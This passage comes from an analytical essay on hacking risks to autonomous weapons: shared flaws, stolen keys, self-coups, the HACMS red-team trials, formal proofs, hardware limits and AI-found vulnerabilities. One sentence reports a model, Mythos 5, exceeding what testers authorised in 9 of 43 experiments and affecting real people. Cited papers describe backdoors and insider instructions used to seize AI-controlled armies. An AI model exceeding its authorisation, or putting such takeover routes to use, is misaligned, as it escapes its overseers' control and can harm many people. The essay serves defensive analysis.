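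| Fleet of 1,000 drones | Average loss per mission | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random faults | 1 | 63 percent | Practically zero |
| One design with a shared flaw | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four independent designs | 1 | About 1 in 250 | 1 in a trillion |

Most armies would probably choose the four designs, because if one were hijacked, the other 750 drones could keep fighting and perhaps shoot down the 250 hijacked ones. But 250 hijacked drones could still kill many people. A government that could not tolerate even one such massacre might prefer a single design that it could defend as well as possible.

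### Are the four designs really independent?

The one in a trillion comes from multiplying the four chances together, which is correct only if an attack on one type makes an attack on the others no likelier. That is hard to believe. Four companies may buy the same navigation chip or copy the same free software library. Even if they write every line themselves, they may all use the same published encryption method, and then a weakness in its mathematics is a weakness in all four drones. (OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms and did not mention weapons, so nobody outside can say whether their discovery affects any.)

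Even a small connection between the four types makes the one-in-a-trillion figure far too low. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per mission that the enemy exploits something all four have in common. The chance of losing the whole fleet is then also about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 million times higher than the first calculation gave. This is still ten times lower than with a single design, so variety does help.

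The four types also have the same enemy, and a spy agency that steals one design from a defence ministry's computers may well find the other three there too. An army that divides its security budget among four designs may also defend each of them less well. If that doubled the chance of an attack on each type to 2 in 1,000, the average loss would double too, to two drones per mission.

The least reliable number in the example may be the 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. A bad solder joint is as likely to fail on a training flight as on the first night of a war, but an enemy with a working exploit can save it for that night. The chance of an attack could therefore be close to zero on most missions and close to certain on the most important one. The army would also learn much less from 3,000 missions without a hijacking than from 3,000 without a solder fault, because the enemy might have no exploit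 or might be waiting to use one.

### How much damage a weapon does before someone stops it

Some failures are worse than others, which the example also ignores. Scharre's report is largely about why they differ. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do between starting to go wrong and being corrected by a person. This depends on the weapon's armament, targets, speed, range and ammunition supply, and on how long an operator needs to notice the problem and act.

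He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, and imagines that each has the same fault and mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets:

- The HARM missile has to be launched at a known or likely radar and flies for about four and a half minutes. It has little opportunity to find the wrong thing, and the operator can decide not to fire another.
- The Harpy, a flying bomb, can circle for over two and a half hours and searches a wide area for any radar. It can hit only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.
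- A hypothetical drone with several missiles asks a person to approve each target. The operator can stop it after the first mistake.
- A hypothetical drone of the same kind needs no approval. It could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

An autonomous weapon and one with a human in the loop could use the same sensor and targeting program, and so misidentify objects equally often, but the autonomous weapon's mistakes can do more damage. Scharre therefore argues that it may be more dangerous even if it fails less often.

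His main real-world example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those were two of only 11 engagements in which it fired, or 18 percent, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But with 60 Patriot batteries in the field and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, the system may have had millions of opportunities to make that mistake. Measured against those opportunities, it was extremely reliable.

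People were in the loop for both shootdowns and did not prevent them, but Scharre points out that they could stop the system afterwards. One of the aircraft, a Tornado, was shot down because the Patriot mistook it for a missile and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly failed. Scharre thinks that a Patriot that nobody could halt might have repeated the error whenever those conditions recurred. An enemy who understood the conditions would try to recreate them.

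Scharre contrasts this with soldiers, whom he calls "idiosyncratic". One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers across a front are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. Soldiers can also ignore an order that makes no sense. If a voice on the radio told them to attack their own side, most would suspect a trick, and they might dismiss target coordinates that matched their own base.

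The contrast between soldiers and drones is fair for an absurd order but weaker for a plausible one. Soldiers share training and doctrine, so a forged order to shell a village that supposedly contains enemy troops might fool nearly all of them. Still, the order would have to reach each unit, and an officer might call headquarters to check. The army would have more time to respond than if 1,000 drones received the order in the same second.

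### Hotel locks and mixed fleets

In computer security, the flaw that affects all 1,000 drones is called a class break, which Schneier defines in *Class Breaks* as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems instead of just one. In his example, a burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every room. That person could then publish the method for people with no skill to use.

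One of his readers objected in a comment under the essay that class breaks are older than computers, since liquid nitrogen and a hammer will break any padlock. But an attacker has to go to each padlock in person, whereas software can spread an attack between networked machines, as it did when Laflamme's attack passed from one humanoid robot to another.

Schneier explains the change by comparing two kinds of insured risk. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood or an earthquake affects everyone or no one. Insurers can handle both, but they have to treat them differently. Computers are moving many risks from the first kind to the second, and attackers, unlike floods, deliberately look for the weakest point. He expects driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers "until suddenly they're not", and the same could be true of a weapon with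 an excellent safety record.

The obvious remedy is to use more than one class of weapon, but weapons with different code may not work well together. Vignard warns that they could even set off a "flash" incident between weapons on the same side. Testing every combination would be difficult, slow and expensive. Four types of drone make six pairs to test, and ten types make 45, not counting larger groups.

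Variety among weapons therefore reduces the risk from enemies but increases the risk of accidents. An army that judged its weapons only by how reliably they worked together would tend to standardise them, making a class break worse. Vignard also expects that flaws shared by autonomous weapons might go unnoticed for longer, because operators are farther from the machines and interact with them less.

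There is probably no best number of types. Going from one type to two helps the most, because a single flaw can then no longer compromise every weapon. Each further type adds cost and more combinations to test. Two designs with separate navigation and encryption may be safer than six that share both.

### Whoever holds the keys

All of these attackers need a flaw. Someone who holds the army's own keys does not.

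Weapons need software updates, and a careful army makes them reject any update without a valid digital signature. The army signs each update with a secret number called a private key, and the weapons check the signature with a matching public key. A similar arrangement can protect commands. This is good authentication, but anyone with the private key can reprogram every weapon that accepts its signatures. The weapons would be working as designed, so no reliability test would show a fault. Using four independent designs offers no protection against this if one office signs the updates for all of them.

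Cools and Maathuis, writing about sensors that autonomous weapons may rely on, note that a system of public and private keys creates two new problems: storing the private key securely and sending keys safely over the air. An outsider might steal the key, a supplier might keep a copy from the factory, or an employee with legitimate access might use it for his own purposes. A server can also grant authority by mistake, as one did when it treated a single customer as the owner of thousands of vacuum cleaners.

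In the worst case, the person misusing the key wants to take over the country as well as the weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the changes that rapid AI progress could bring, argues that automated armies could make coups more likely. It describes several ways to take over the AI systems that control such an army, including political subversion, backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions secretly inserted by insiders. The attackers might be foreign enemies, staff at the companies that built the army, or leaders already in office who stage a self-coup to escape the limits on their power.

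The paper adds that enemies would find a cyberattack on such an army especially attractive, because it would give them the army's power as well as taking it from the owner. If an enemy hijacks 1,000 drones instead of bombing them, the owner not only loses the drones but also has to face them.

A self-coup does not fit neatly into the definition of hacking, which depends on whether the owner gave permission. A president who turns the army's drones on parliament may be using valid keys that he is entitled to hold, and the drones could not distinguish his orders from lawful ones. But the drones belong to the state, and no lawful authority has permitted this use of them, so he seems closer to the technician who secretly installs his own code than to an owner misusing his own property.

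*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Strong states depend on virtues like loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which a machine can only simulate. AI agents might act unpredictably, break the law or undermine the regime, and the rulers would have no way to punish them. Automation would also leave the state with more unemployed and resentful citizens.

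The two papers seem to be about different machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* discusses agents built on language models, which may be complicated enough to surprise their owners. A drone like the Russian Molniya is much too simple to rebel, but it has no loyalty either, so anyone who can load its software can use it, whether the ruler, a rival general or a foreign spy. A dictator with an army of such drones would need to worry less about mutiny and more about whoever looks after the keys.

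All this is a forecast. No one is known to have seized a country with hijacked or reprogrammed weapons. Today's drones still need people to charge their batteries, load their warheads and carry them to the launch site, and those people could refuse. The danger grows as machines take over that work too.

### Staged updates, divided keys and obedient soldiers

One way an army can make the keys less powerful is to install each update on a few weapons first and watch them for a while before sending it to the rest. If a bad update makes the first ten of 1,000 drones fail, the other 990 are safe. Because this is partly a reliability test, it works well against mistakes but less well against an attacker, who can write an update that behaves perfectly until a certain date, by which time all 1,000 drones will have it.

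Patching also takes time, and the old flaw stays open in most of the weapons while the army waits. Hackers broke into the credit-rating company Equifax in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months, according to Vice's *Patching is failing as a security paradigm*.

Another method is to divide the authority, so that no single person can sign an update or give certain orders. Suppose five officials each hold part of a key and any three can use it together. If an enemy has a 5 percent chance of bribing, threatening or deceiving each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of compromising at least three is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single keyholder. Dividing authority slows decisions, and in a war it may be hard to reach three of the five.

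This protection again depends on the officials being independent. If the president appoints all five and can dismiss any who refuse, a president planning a self-coup could win over three of them far more easily than three independent people. Dividing the key among officials who answer to different institutions, such as the courts and the legislature, would be safer, though few generals would want software updates to require a judge's signature.

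Human armies have also obeyed usurpers, without any hacking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile as its precedent for a sudden AI takeover. On September 11, 1973, the Chilean military overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, whose coalition had increased its share of the vote six months earlier. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship, during which the regime reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands.

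Chile's example is a serious objection to the idea that soldiers protect a country because they do not all fail in the same way. Soldiers do not decide independently whether to obey an illegal order. They watch each other and fear punishment, and a few who refuse can be arrested or shot. If 1,000 soldiers did decide independently, and each had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would obey would be only about 1 in 23,000. Even then, a coup could succeed without everyone's obedience.

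Plotters in a human army need the support of many people, any of whom might warn the government or hesitate at the wrong moment. They cannot be sure beforehand how many will obey. Someone who controls the keys to a fleet of armed robots could test in advance whether the robots obey, and might need only a few technicians to cooperate.

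## Which defences work, and how far

An army that guards its cryptographic keys perfectly can still lose a drone to a false satellite signal or a bug in the code that reads incoming messages. The fifth premise, that defences do not lower the risk enough, therefore needs to be checked separately for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Main defences | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the software | Separated internal networks, code with a proof of correctness | Unproved parts, mistakes in what the proof says |
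| Capturing the command link | Authenticated commands | Jamming, stolen keys, a compromised console |
| Deceiving the sensors | Comparing several independent sensors | Slow deceptions, and tricks that fool all the sensors |
| Tampering before delivery | Signed updates | Anything already wrong when the maker signed |

Hardware limits, such as a small fuel tank, reduce what an attacker can do with a machine after taking it over, but they don't prevent the takeover.

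### Authenticated commands and signed updates

The operator's console sends each authenticated command with a number calculated from the command and a secret key. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the results differ. Anyone can calculate the checksum that messages on a car's CAN bus often carry, but calculating this number requires the key. If the number is 64 bits long, a guess has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being right. Each command also needs a counter, so that the robot can ignore any command it has already received. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to advance and replay it an hour later.

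This protection is cheap and well understood, and it would have kept strangers on the Vision 60's Wi-Fi from steering it. It does not help against jamming or someone at the real console.

The code that does the checking can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's model found the flaw and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

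A machine also has to do some processing on a message before it can check who sent it. In November 2026 a security firm published a flaw in Java's routine for decoding a common text format. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), several widely used web programs run that routine on login details before checking them, so an attacker would not need a valid password. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimates in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) that roughly 80 percent of publicly listed vulnerabilities involve parsers, the code that turns incoming data into something a program can use.

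Signed updates would have blocked the third stage of the Jeep attack, in which Valasek and Miller replaced a chip's firmware. In a well-designed machine, a small component called the root of trust checks the firmware's signature before the firmware runs. It should also reject old versions, which have valid signatures too but may contain publicly known flaws.

The root of trust can fail as well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a model found an error in the update process of Caliptra, a root of trust built into chips. The error could have let a chip run unverified firmware. A patch was out by the time Anthropic announced the error.

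Even a perfect signature check shows only who approved an update, so it does not catch a model that was poisoned before its maker signed it.

### Proving that code is correct

The best evidence that defences can work comes from a DARPA programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack two aircraft before and after engineers rebuilt the aircraft's software. The two were a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

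Both aircraft were easy to hack at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got into the ordinary quadcopter through its video camera, replaced its command link's encryption keys, and flew it back to their own base. In 2013 the red team gained enough control of the Little Bird to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by people who worked on the project. DARPA says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter could not be hacked.

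The Little Bird had a weakness like the one in the cars. Its mission computer, which communicated with the ground and handled the camera, ran one large program, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest. The HACMS engineers decided to divide the program into compartments and to prove mathematically that nothing could cross from one to another.

Such a proof, called formal verification, shows that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. For example, a program that limits a drone's speed might output 20 if the requested speed is above 20 metres per second, and otherwise output the request. The specification is that the output never exceeds 20. If the request is above 20, the output is exactly 20, and if not, the output equals the request, which is at most 20. These two cases cover every possible request, so the proof is complete without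 any tests. Real proofs are far longer, and engineers use a separate program to check every step.

Trying to prove that a system is free of a flaw can also expose flaws that tests miss. If one message out of 18 quintillion shut a weapon down, engineers could not prove that no message does, and the failed attempt would show them where to look.

The HACMS engineers used seL4, a kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, to isolate programs from each other. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The proofs show that seL4's code does what its specification describes. They also show that, when seL4 is suitably configured, a program running on it can never change data it has no permission to change, or gain permissions that the designers did not allow for, even if an attacker wrote the program.

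### The attacks on the Little Bird

Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, did most of the rebuilding. They put the camera software, which they expected to have flaws, in a compartment running ordinary Linux. Software in the other compartments handled encryption and the mission, and passed only authenticated commands to the computer that flew the helicopter.

The red team then had six weeks to break in, with all the code and documentation and access to all the helicopter's external communications. When its first attacks failed, the project gave it full control of the camera compartment, as if it had already hacked that part. The team could not break out of that compartment, and the worst it could do was send false camera data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it.

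In February 2017 the team attacked again while the Little Bird flew itself around hills in Arizona. One attack came from the camera software and another from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept to its course and the safety pilot (DARPA's account mentions two) never touched the controls. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later failed to break into the rebuilt quadcopter.

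These trials disprove the strongest version of the fifth premise, that a capable attacker will always get through. The red team had more help than most enemies would get. Its six weeks were short compared with the years a hostile state might spend, but the separation between compartments does not depend on how long an attacker tries to break it.

The other parts of the helicopter had weaker assurance:

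| Part of the Little Bird's software | What the engineers had established |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | A proof that the code meets its specification and keeps compartments apart |
| Layout of the compartments | A proof that the set-up matches the design, though for the start-up program it covers only a model of the code |
| Communication, encryption and mission software | A programming language that rules out many crashes and memory errors, but no proof that the software does the right thing |
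| Networking | Carefully written ordinary code |
| Camera and its Linux system | Nothing, since the engineers relied on the walls around it |

The project's own account says that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system "remains informal". The analysis also assumed that nobody could guess the encryption key, and it did not cover jamming. DARPA's summary says the agency's tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all of the Pentagon's present and future systems, which goes well beyond what the HACMS engineers proved.

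An autonomous weapon would also be harder to divide up safely than the Little Bird. The camera was one of the helicopter's less critical parts. But if a weapon finds its own targets, an attacker who controlled only the camera compartment might be able to make it identify a bus as a tank, even though they could not fly it.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof that software meets its specification does not protect against flaws in the specification. HACMS researchers also built SMACCMPilot, an autopilot that accepts only authenticated, correctly formed commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this does not help if the protocol allows a correctly formed command that harms the drone. Such a command could crash the drone even though the code meets its specification.

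In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green gives a related warning about machine-checked proofs of attacks on encryption. They depend heavily on the theorem's wording, he says, which often takes a human expert to check. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as worded, but not that it was the right theorem to prove.

Proofs about code also don't show that the sensor readings are accurate. Even if an engineer had proved that the Hornet Mini would descend whenever GPS showed it rising, the Texas team's false signals would still have worked.

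Learned models are harder still to verify, because nobody can write the specification. "Never attack a bus" is clear to a person, but a proof would need a mathematical definition of which possible camera images contain a bus. If engineers had that definition, they would not need to train a model to recognise buses. They can prove narrower facts, such as that slightly changing a few pixels in one particular image will not change its label, but that would not cover a patterned sheet on the ground.

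### Why so few machines have such proofs

DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But SMACCMPilot never came into wide use, and some of the follow-up work is still in the laboratory. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran software for a multi-drone surveillance mission on seL4, in a simulation that included some real hardware.

One reason is the effort required. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). If effort grew in proportion to code size, proving 20 million lines of code, roughly the amount in an F-35, would take 40,000 person-years. HACMS avoided most of this work by proving the barriers between software components rather than all the code inside them, and other machines can reuse the kernel.

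AI is now making proofs much cheaper. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reported that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to write about 180 million lines of proof for 123 open-source libraries. A separate program checked the proofs, which show that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, will not cause a crash under stated conditions. This is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, and the work covers only simple, single-threaded programs in a modelled environment. Still, a maker of cheap drones might soon afford proofs that only a large research programme could pay for in 2013.

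### Sensors that check each other

A second sensor can sometimes expose a deception. If GPS shows that a drone has moved 500 metres in ten seconds but its motion sensors show 200, its software can detect that something is wrong.

Motion sensors drift, though, so designers have to tolerate some difference between the position they give and the satellite position. If the drift is 1 percent of the distance flown, the software has to accept a difference of about a kilometre after 100 kilometres, and a patient spoofer can move the drone that far off course by staying within the margin. Comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain would reduce the error, but not over cloud, snow or open sea.

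Designers must also decide what the machine does when its sensors give conflicting readings. If it stops, an enemy can stop it by fooling any one sensor. If it follows the majority of three sensors, an enemy has to fool two, which is harder but still possible when two of them are cameras running the same model. For a weapon, the safest rule is probably to hold fire and keep flying. An army in battle may object to that rule because it lets a cheap decoy protect a real tank.

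### Limits built into the hardware

An attacker who controls a weapon's computer can remove any limit that exists only in software. Removing a hardware limit that doesn't depend on that computer requires tools and physical access to the machine.

Limits on how many shots a weapon can fire, and how often, are the easiest defences to make robust. A robot carrying ten rounds can fire only ten times, whoever commands it. A simple circuit between the computer and the trigger, with no radio and no software to update, could also limit it to one shot a minute. If someone hijacked the robot, its owners would then have up to nine minutes after the first shot to stop it before it fired the last.

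Limits on when the weapon can fire are almost as good. A separate timer can cut power to the firing circuit two hours after launch. But the timer needs its own clock, because an attacker can forge the time in satellite signals as well as the position.

Limits on where a weapon can fire are weakest when the weapon moves, since a boundary on a map is useless if the navigation system gives a false position. Limiting fuel is cruder but harder to defeat. A drone that can fly only 50 kilometres cannot hit a city 80 kilometres away. A gun turret in a fixed position can have metal stops that prevent it from turning towards its own barracks.

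These limits also restrict the rightful owner. An enemy who learns that a gun can fire only once a minute will send two drones at once. Armies will probably accept limits that barely hinder them, such as a timer on a drone that flies for only 20 minutes anyway, and resist the others.

### Shut-off and self-destruct devices

A remote shut-off switch meant to stop a hijacked robot can itself be attacked. Outsiders could trigger the emergency stops on the Raven II surgical robot and the Vision 60, and Makris could override the one on the Yarbo mower.

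Jamming makes a shutoff harder to design. A jammer can block the order to a weapon that shuts off only on command, but if weapons shut off whenever they lose the signal, a jammer can disable every one in range.

One compromise is a permission to fire that expires. The owner sends an authenticated signal that lets the weapon fire for, say, ten minutes, and a separate circuit disarms it if no new signal arrives in that time. A hijacker without the permission key could use the weapon for ten minutes at most, while an enemy who wanted to disarm it would have to jam it for up to ten minutes. A shorter period gives more protection against hijackers but less against jammers. A weapon with no receiver can't get these signals, so it can have only a timer.

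Unlike a shut-off switch, a self-destruct charge keeps the enemy from studying a lost drone, the way Ukrainian investigators studied the Russian Molniyas that failed to explode. It is also more dangerous, because a false trigger could kill the soldiers loading the drone, and an attacker who forged the order could destroy a whole fleet at once without learning how to fly it.

A weapon that goes dead is less dangerous because nobody can revive it by radio once its battery has run down. Amended Protocol II, part of a UN treaty on conventional weapons, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or disable themselves. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

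### AI finds flaws faster than owners fix them

How well these defences hold up depends on how easily attackers can find the remaining flaws, and AI has made that much easier. Help Net Security describes tests in which Anthropic gave its models old versions of four open-source projects containing 21 known logic errors, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recalled some of the bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognised, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine.

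When the researchers told an earlier model, Mythos 5, which rule each program was supposed to follow, the number of flaws it found by reviewing code rose from 11 to 20. This favours defenders, because a weapon's designers already know what their code should do, while an enemy has to work it out.

Defenders have also had the strongest models first. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's security model confirmed at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026 (凤凰网, *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞*, 2026). Testing that year also uncovered vulnerabilities in secret US government systems (Fadilpašić, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, 2026). Since the end of November, approved customers have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on data covered by US arms-export rules, so weapons makers can search their own restricted code for flaws. They would be wise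 to keep it away from live weapons, because in 9 of 43 experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised and affected real people or organisations (凤凰网, 2026).

Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure programme had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers had confirmed patches for 629, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Maintainers may not have reached many of the others yet.

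The time available to repair flaws is shrinking. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days so that the software's owner can fix it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut this to 30 days for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Details may also leak before even a short secrecy period ends. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, issued emergency fixes for critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. According to Hackaday, the developers had to rush out the release because details had leaked early.

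PHP's users could at least install the fix that day. Anthropic allows for longer deadlines where software is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and robots and weapons are also hard to update. Their makers often use the same free libraries as web companies. Once a library's maintainers publish a fix to protect web servers, an enemy can read it to learn what was wrong, then look for the old version in a captured drone.

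AI therefore helps the defender before a weapon leaves the factory, when its maker has the code, the specification and perhaps a better model than the enemy. Afterwards it increasingly helps the attacker, because the code may stay the same for years while the enemy's models improve. Software that a navy loads in 2026 and never updates, for example, has to withstand attackers using the models of 2030.

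### New cryptography for old machines

Authenticated commands and signed updates depend on sound cryptography, and weaknesses in it can be discovered after a machine is in service. OpenAI and Anthropic announced such weaknesses on December 5, 2026. Both companies reported them to the US government and are restricting access to the findings. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and which the US government adopted to resist future quantum computers.

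The companies named no algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public, so it would be wrong to conclude that anyone can now hijack weapons this way. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, US agencies said on December 2 that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography, though the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat". Both assessments can be true if the danger is mainly to equipment that will still be in use years from now.

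If somebody steals a key, the owner can replace it (re-keying). If the mathematics is weak, a new key of the same kind may be no safer, and the owner has to replace the algorithm. This is mostly a software change on a website, but on a weapon the part that checks firmware signatures may be fixed in a chip so that no attacker can alter it. The NSA warned that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). In instructions that cover weapons equipment, the agency tells owners to plan for replacing hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It also calls for enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms, which a cheap drone may not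 have.

The timing of the change also matters, because a machine in the field will accept the new signature-checking software only if it is signed with the old algorithm. While that algorithm is sound, the owner can switch thousands of machines remotely. Once an enemy can forge the old signatures, a false update would pass the same check as the real one, and technicians would have to visit every machine.

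The Pentagon had begun preparing before the announcement. A November 2025 memo ordered every part of the department to list all the cryptography it uses, including in weapons programmes and unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto*. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the Pentagon's strategy calls for quantum-resistant cryptography on high-impact systems by 2030 and on the rest of the force by 2031.

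Single-use drones are easy to switch to a new algorithm, because the next batch can be built with it. An uncrewed vessel waiting at sea without a radio link would have to return to port for the update.

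## Whether the risk of hacking is a reason to refuse robots lethal roles

Even if all five premises of the argument from hacking were true without exception, it would not follow that robots must not kill. An army that gives up a robot will usually do the same job with something else, such as a soldier, a piloted aircraft or a missile, and an enemy may be able to subvert that too.

### The missing premise

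Enemies have long turned soldiers against their own side. In August 2023 a Russian pilot, Maksim Kuzminov, flew his Mi-8 military helicopter to Ukraine under an arrangement with Ukrainian intelligence, so Ukraine got the helicopter without hacking it. In Afghanistan in 2012, men in Afghan army and police uniforms killed dozens of the foreign soldiers working alongside them.

Weapons with people aboard also contain software. The F-35 has a pilot, but it also has millions of lines of code. Much of the evidence that outsiders can take over machines comes from ones with people at the controls, such as the hacked Jeep. If the risk of hacking were enough by itself to forbid a machine to kill, it would rule out most modern fighter jets as well as robots.

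The argument needs a sixth premise, which is that a robot in a lethal role would cause more harm through subversion than the best alternative would, and that this extra harm would outweigh whatever the robot saves.

Whether armed robots save lives on balance can depend on a risk of hijacking so small that nobody knows how to measure it. Suppose a fleet saves the lives of 20 soldiers a year, and an enemy who hijacked the whole fleet would kill 5,000 people. Leaving aside the risk from disloyal soldiers, the fleet causes more deaths than it prevents, on average, if the chance of a hijacking is above 20/5,000, or 0.4 percent a year, which is one hijacking in 250 years.

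But the army can reduce the deaths from a hijacking by giving each robot less ammunition. If a hijacking would kill 500 people instead of 5,000, the break-even chance would rise to 4 percent a year, or one hijacking in 25 years. A government that particularly feared a massacre might still refuse the fleet at those odds.

### The case for the premise, and the reply

Robots differ from soldiers mainly in how easily an enemy can repeat a success. Kuzminov delivered one helicopter, and to get a second, Ukrainian intelligence would have had to find another willing pilot. If robots share a flaw, an attacker could use it to take over the whole fleet, perhaps without entering the country. AI is also making exploits easier to find, while it has presumably done less to make pilots easier to recruit.

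Lack of experience with hacked robots is another reason to hesitate before giving them lethal roles. Armies have long dealt with desertion and mutiny, and have developed courts, pay systems and military police to limit them. No army has yet fought with a large fleet of autonomous weapons that an enemy turned against it. Caution is reasonable when the worst case is that large and nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

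The best reply is that these dangers come from how an army builds and connects its robots, and it can build them differently. An attacker could do far less damage with ten robots that have separate keys, little ammunition and a physical switch in each firing circuit than with a thousand that accept orders signed with one key and can all be turned at once. Crewed weapons can also fail together, as the F-22s did at the date line, so an army that banned robots but kept its networked jets would still be exposed to shared flaws. The rebuilt Little Bird helicopter showed that good engineering can keep skilled attackers away from the flight controls.

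That reply succeeds against a ban on all armed robots. It is less convincing as a defence of what armies are buying, because they mostly want large numbers of cheap drones rather than Little Birds, and the Pentagon has cut its independent testers. The sixth premise looks true for large fleets that share software or keys and can attack people without approval, but false for a few fixed weapons with a crew beside them.

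### Who wants which limits, and why

Few people in the policy debate make the comparison explicitly. Hacking tends to be one worry on a longer list.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition argued that such weapons were already on the battlefield in Ukraine and that states should start negotiating a treaty. The ICRC wants similar bans and restrictions. It stresses that armies have trouble predicting and limiting what these weapons do, which makes it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians.

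Researchers have supported the campaign with open letters. In a 2015 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, AI and robotics researchers predicted an arms race that would end with cheap autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators. In 2017, more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN and named hacked weapons among the dangers.

The fear that criminals will get such weapons is related to but separate from the fear of hacking, since a gang that buys its own drones does not need to hijack anyone else's. The proposed ban would help against hacking by reducing the number of weapons that can fire at people without approval. But it would leave remotely piloted drones in service, and an enemy could still capture their command links.

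In 2016, Paul Scharre proposed keeping a human in the loop. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* quotes his warning of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. He lists hacking as one of the causes, and thought armies could reduce the risk but never eliminate it. Scharre comes closest to arguing for the comparative premise, because he compares similar weapons with and without a human in the loop. His remedy, however, leaves the command link open to attack.

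US policy, which Scharre helped write while at the Pentagon, permits autonomous weapons that pass certain reviews, tests and security checks, and does not require a person to approve each attack. The policy may be moving further from Scharre's advice. According to April 2026 targeting guidance described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible if the guidance is about the future and the official was describing the present.

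Some British officials want fewer limits on autonomous weapons because they expect opponents to accept none. One said that adversaries do not care whether a human is in the loop. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, has said that Britain needs to be able to remove the human from the loop when necessary. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules in February 2026 because it considered them out of date, though the government still says it does not intend to develop weapons that kill without human control. The existing rules, from 2022, call for human involvement "appropriate to the context", a loose standard that leaves room for a great deal of autonomy.

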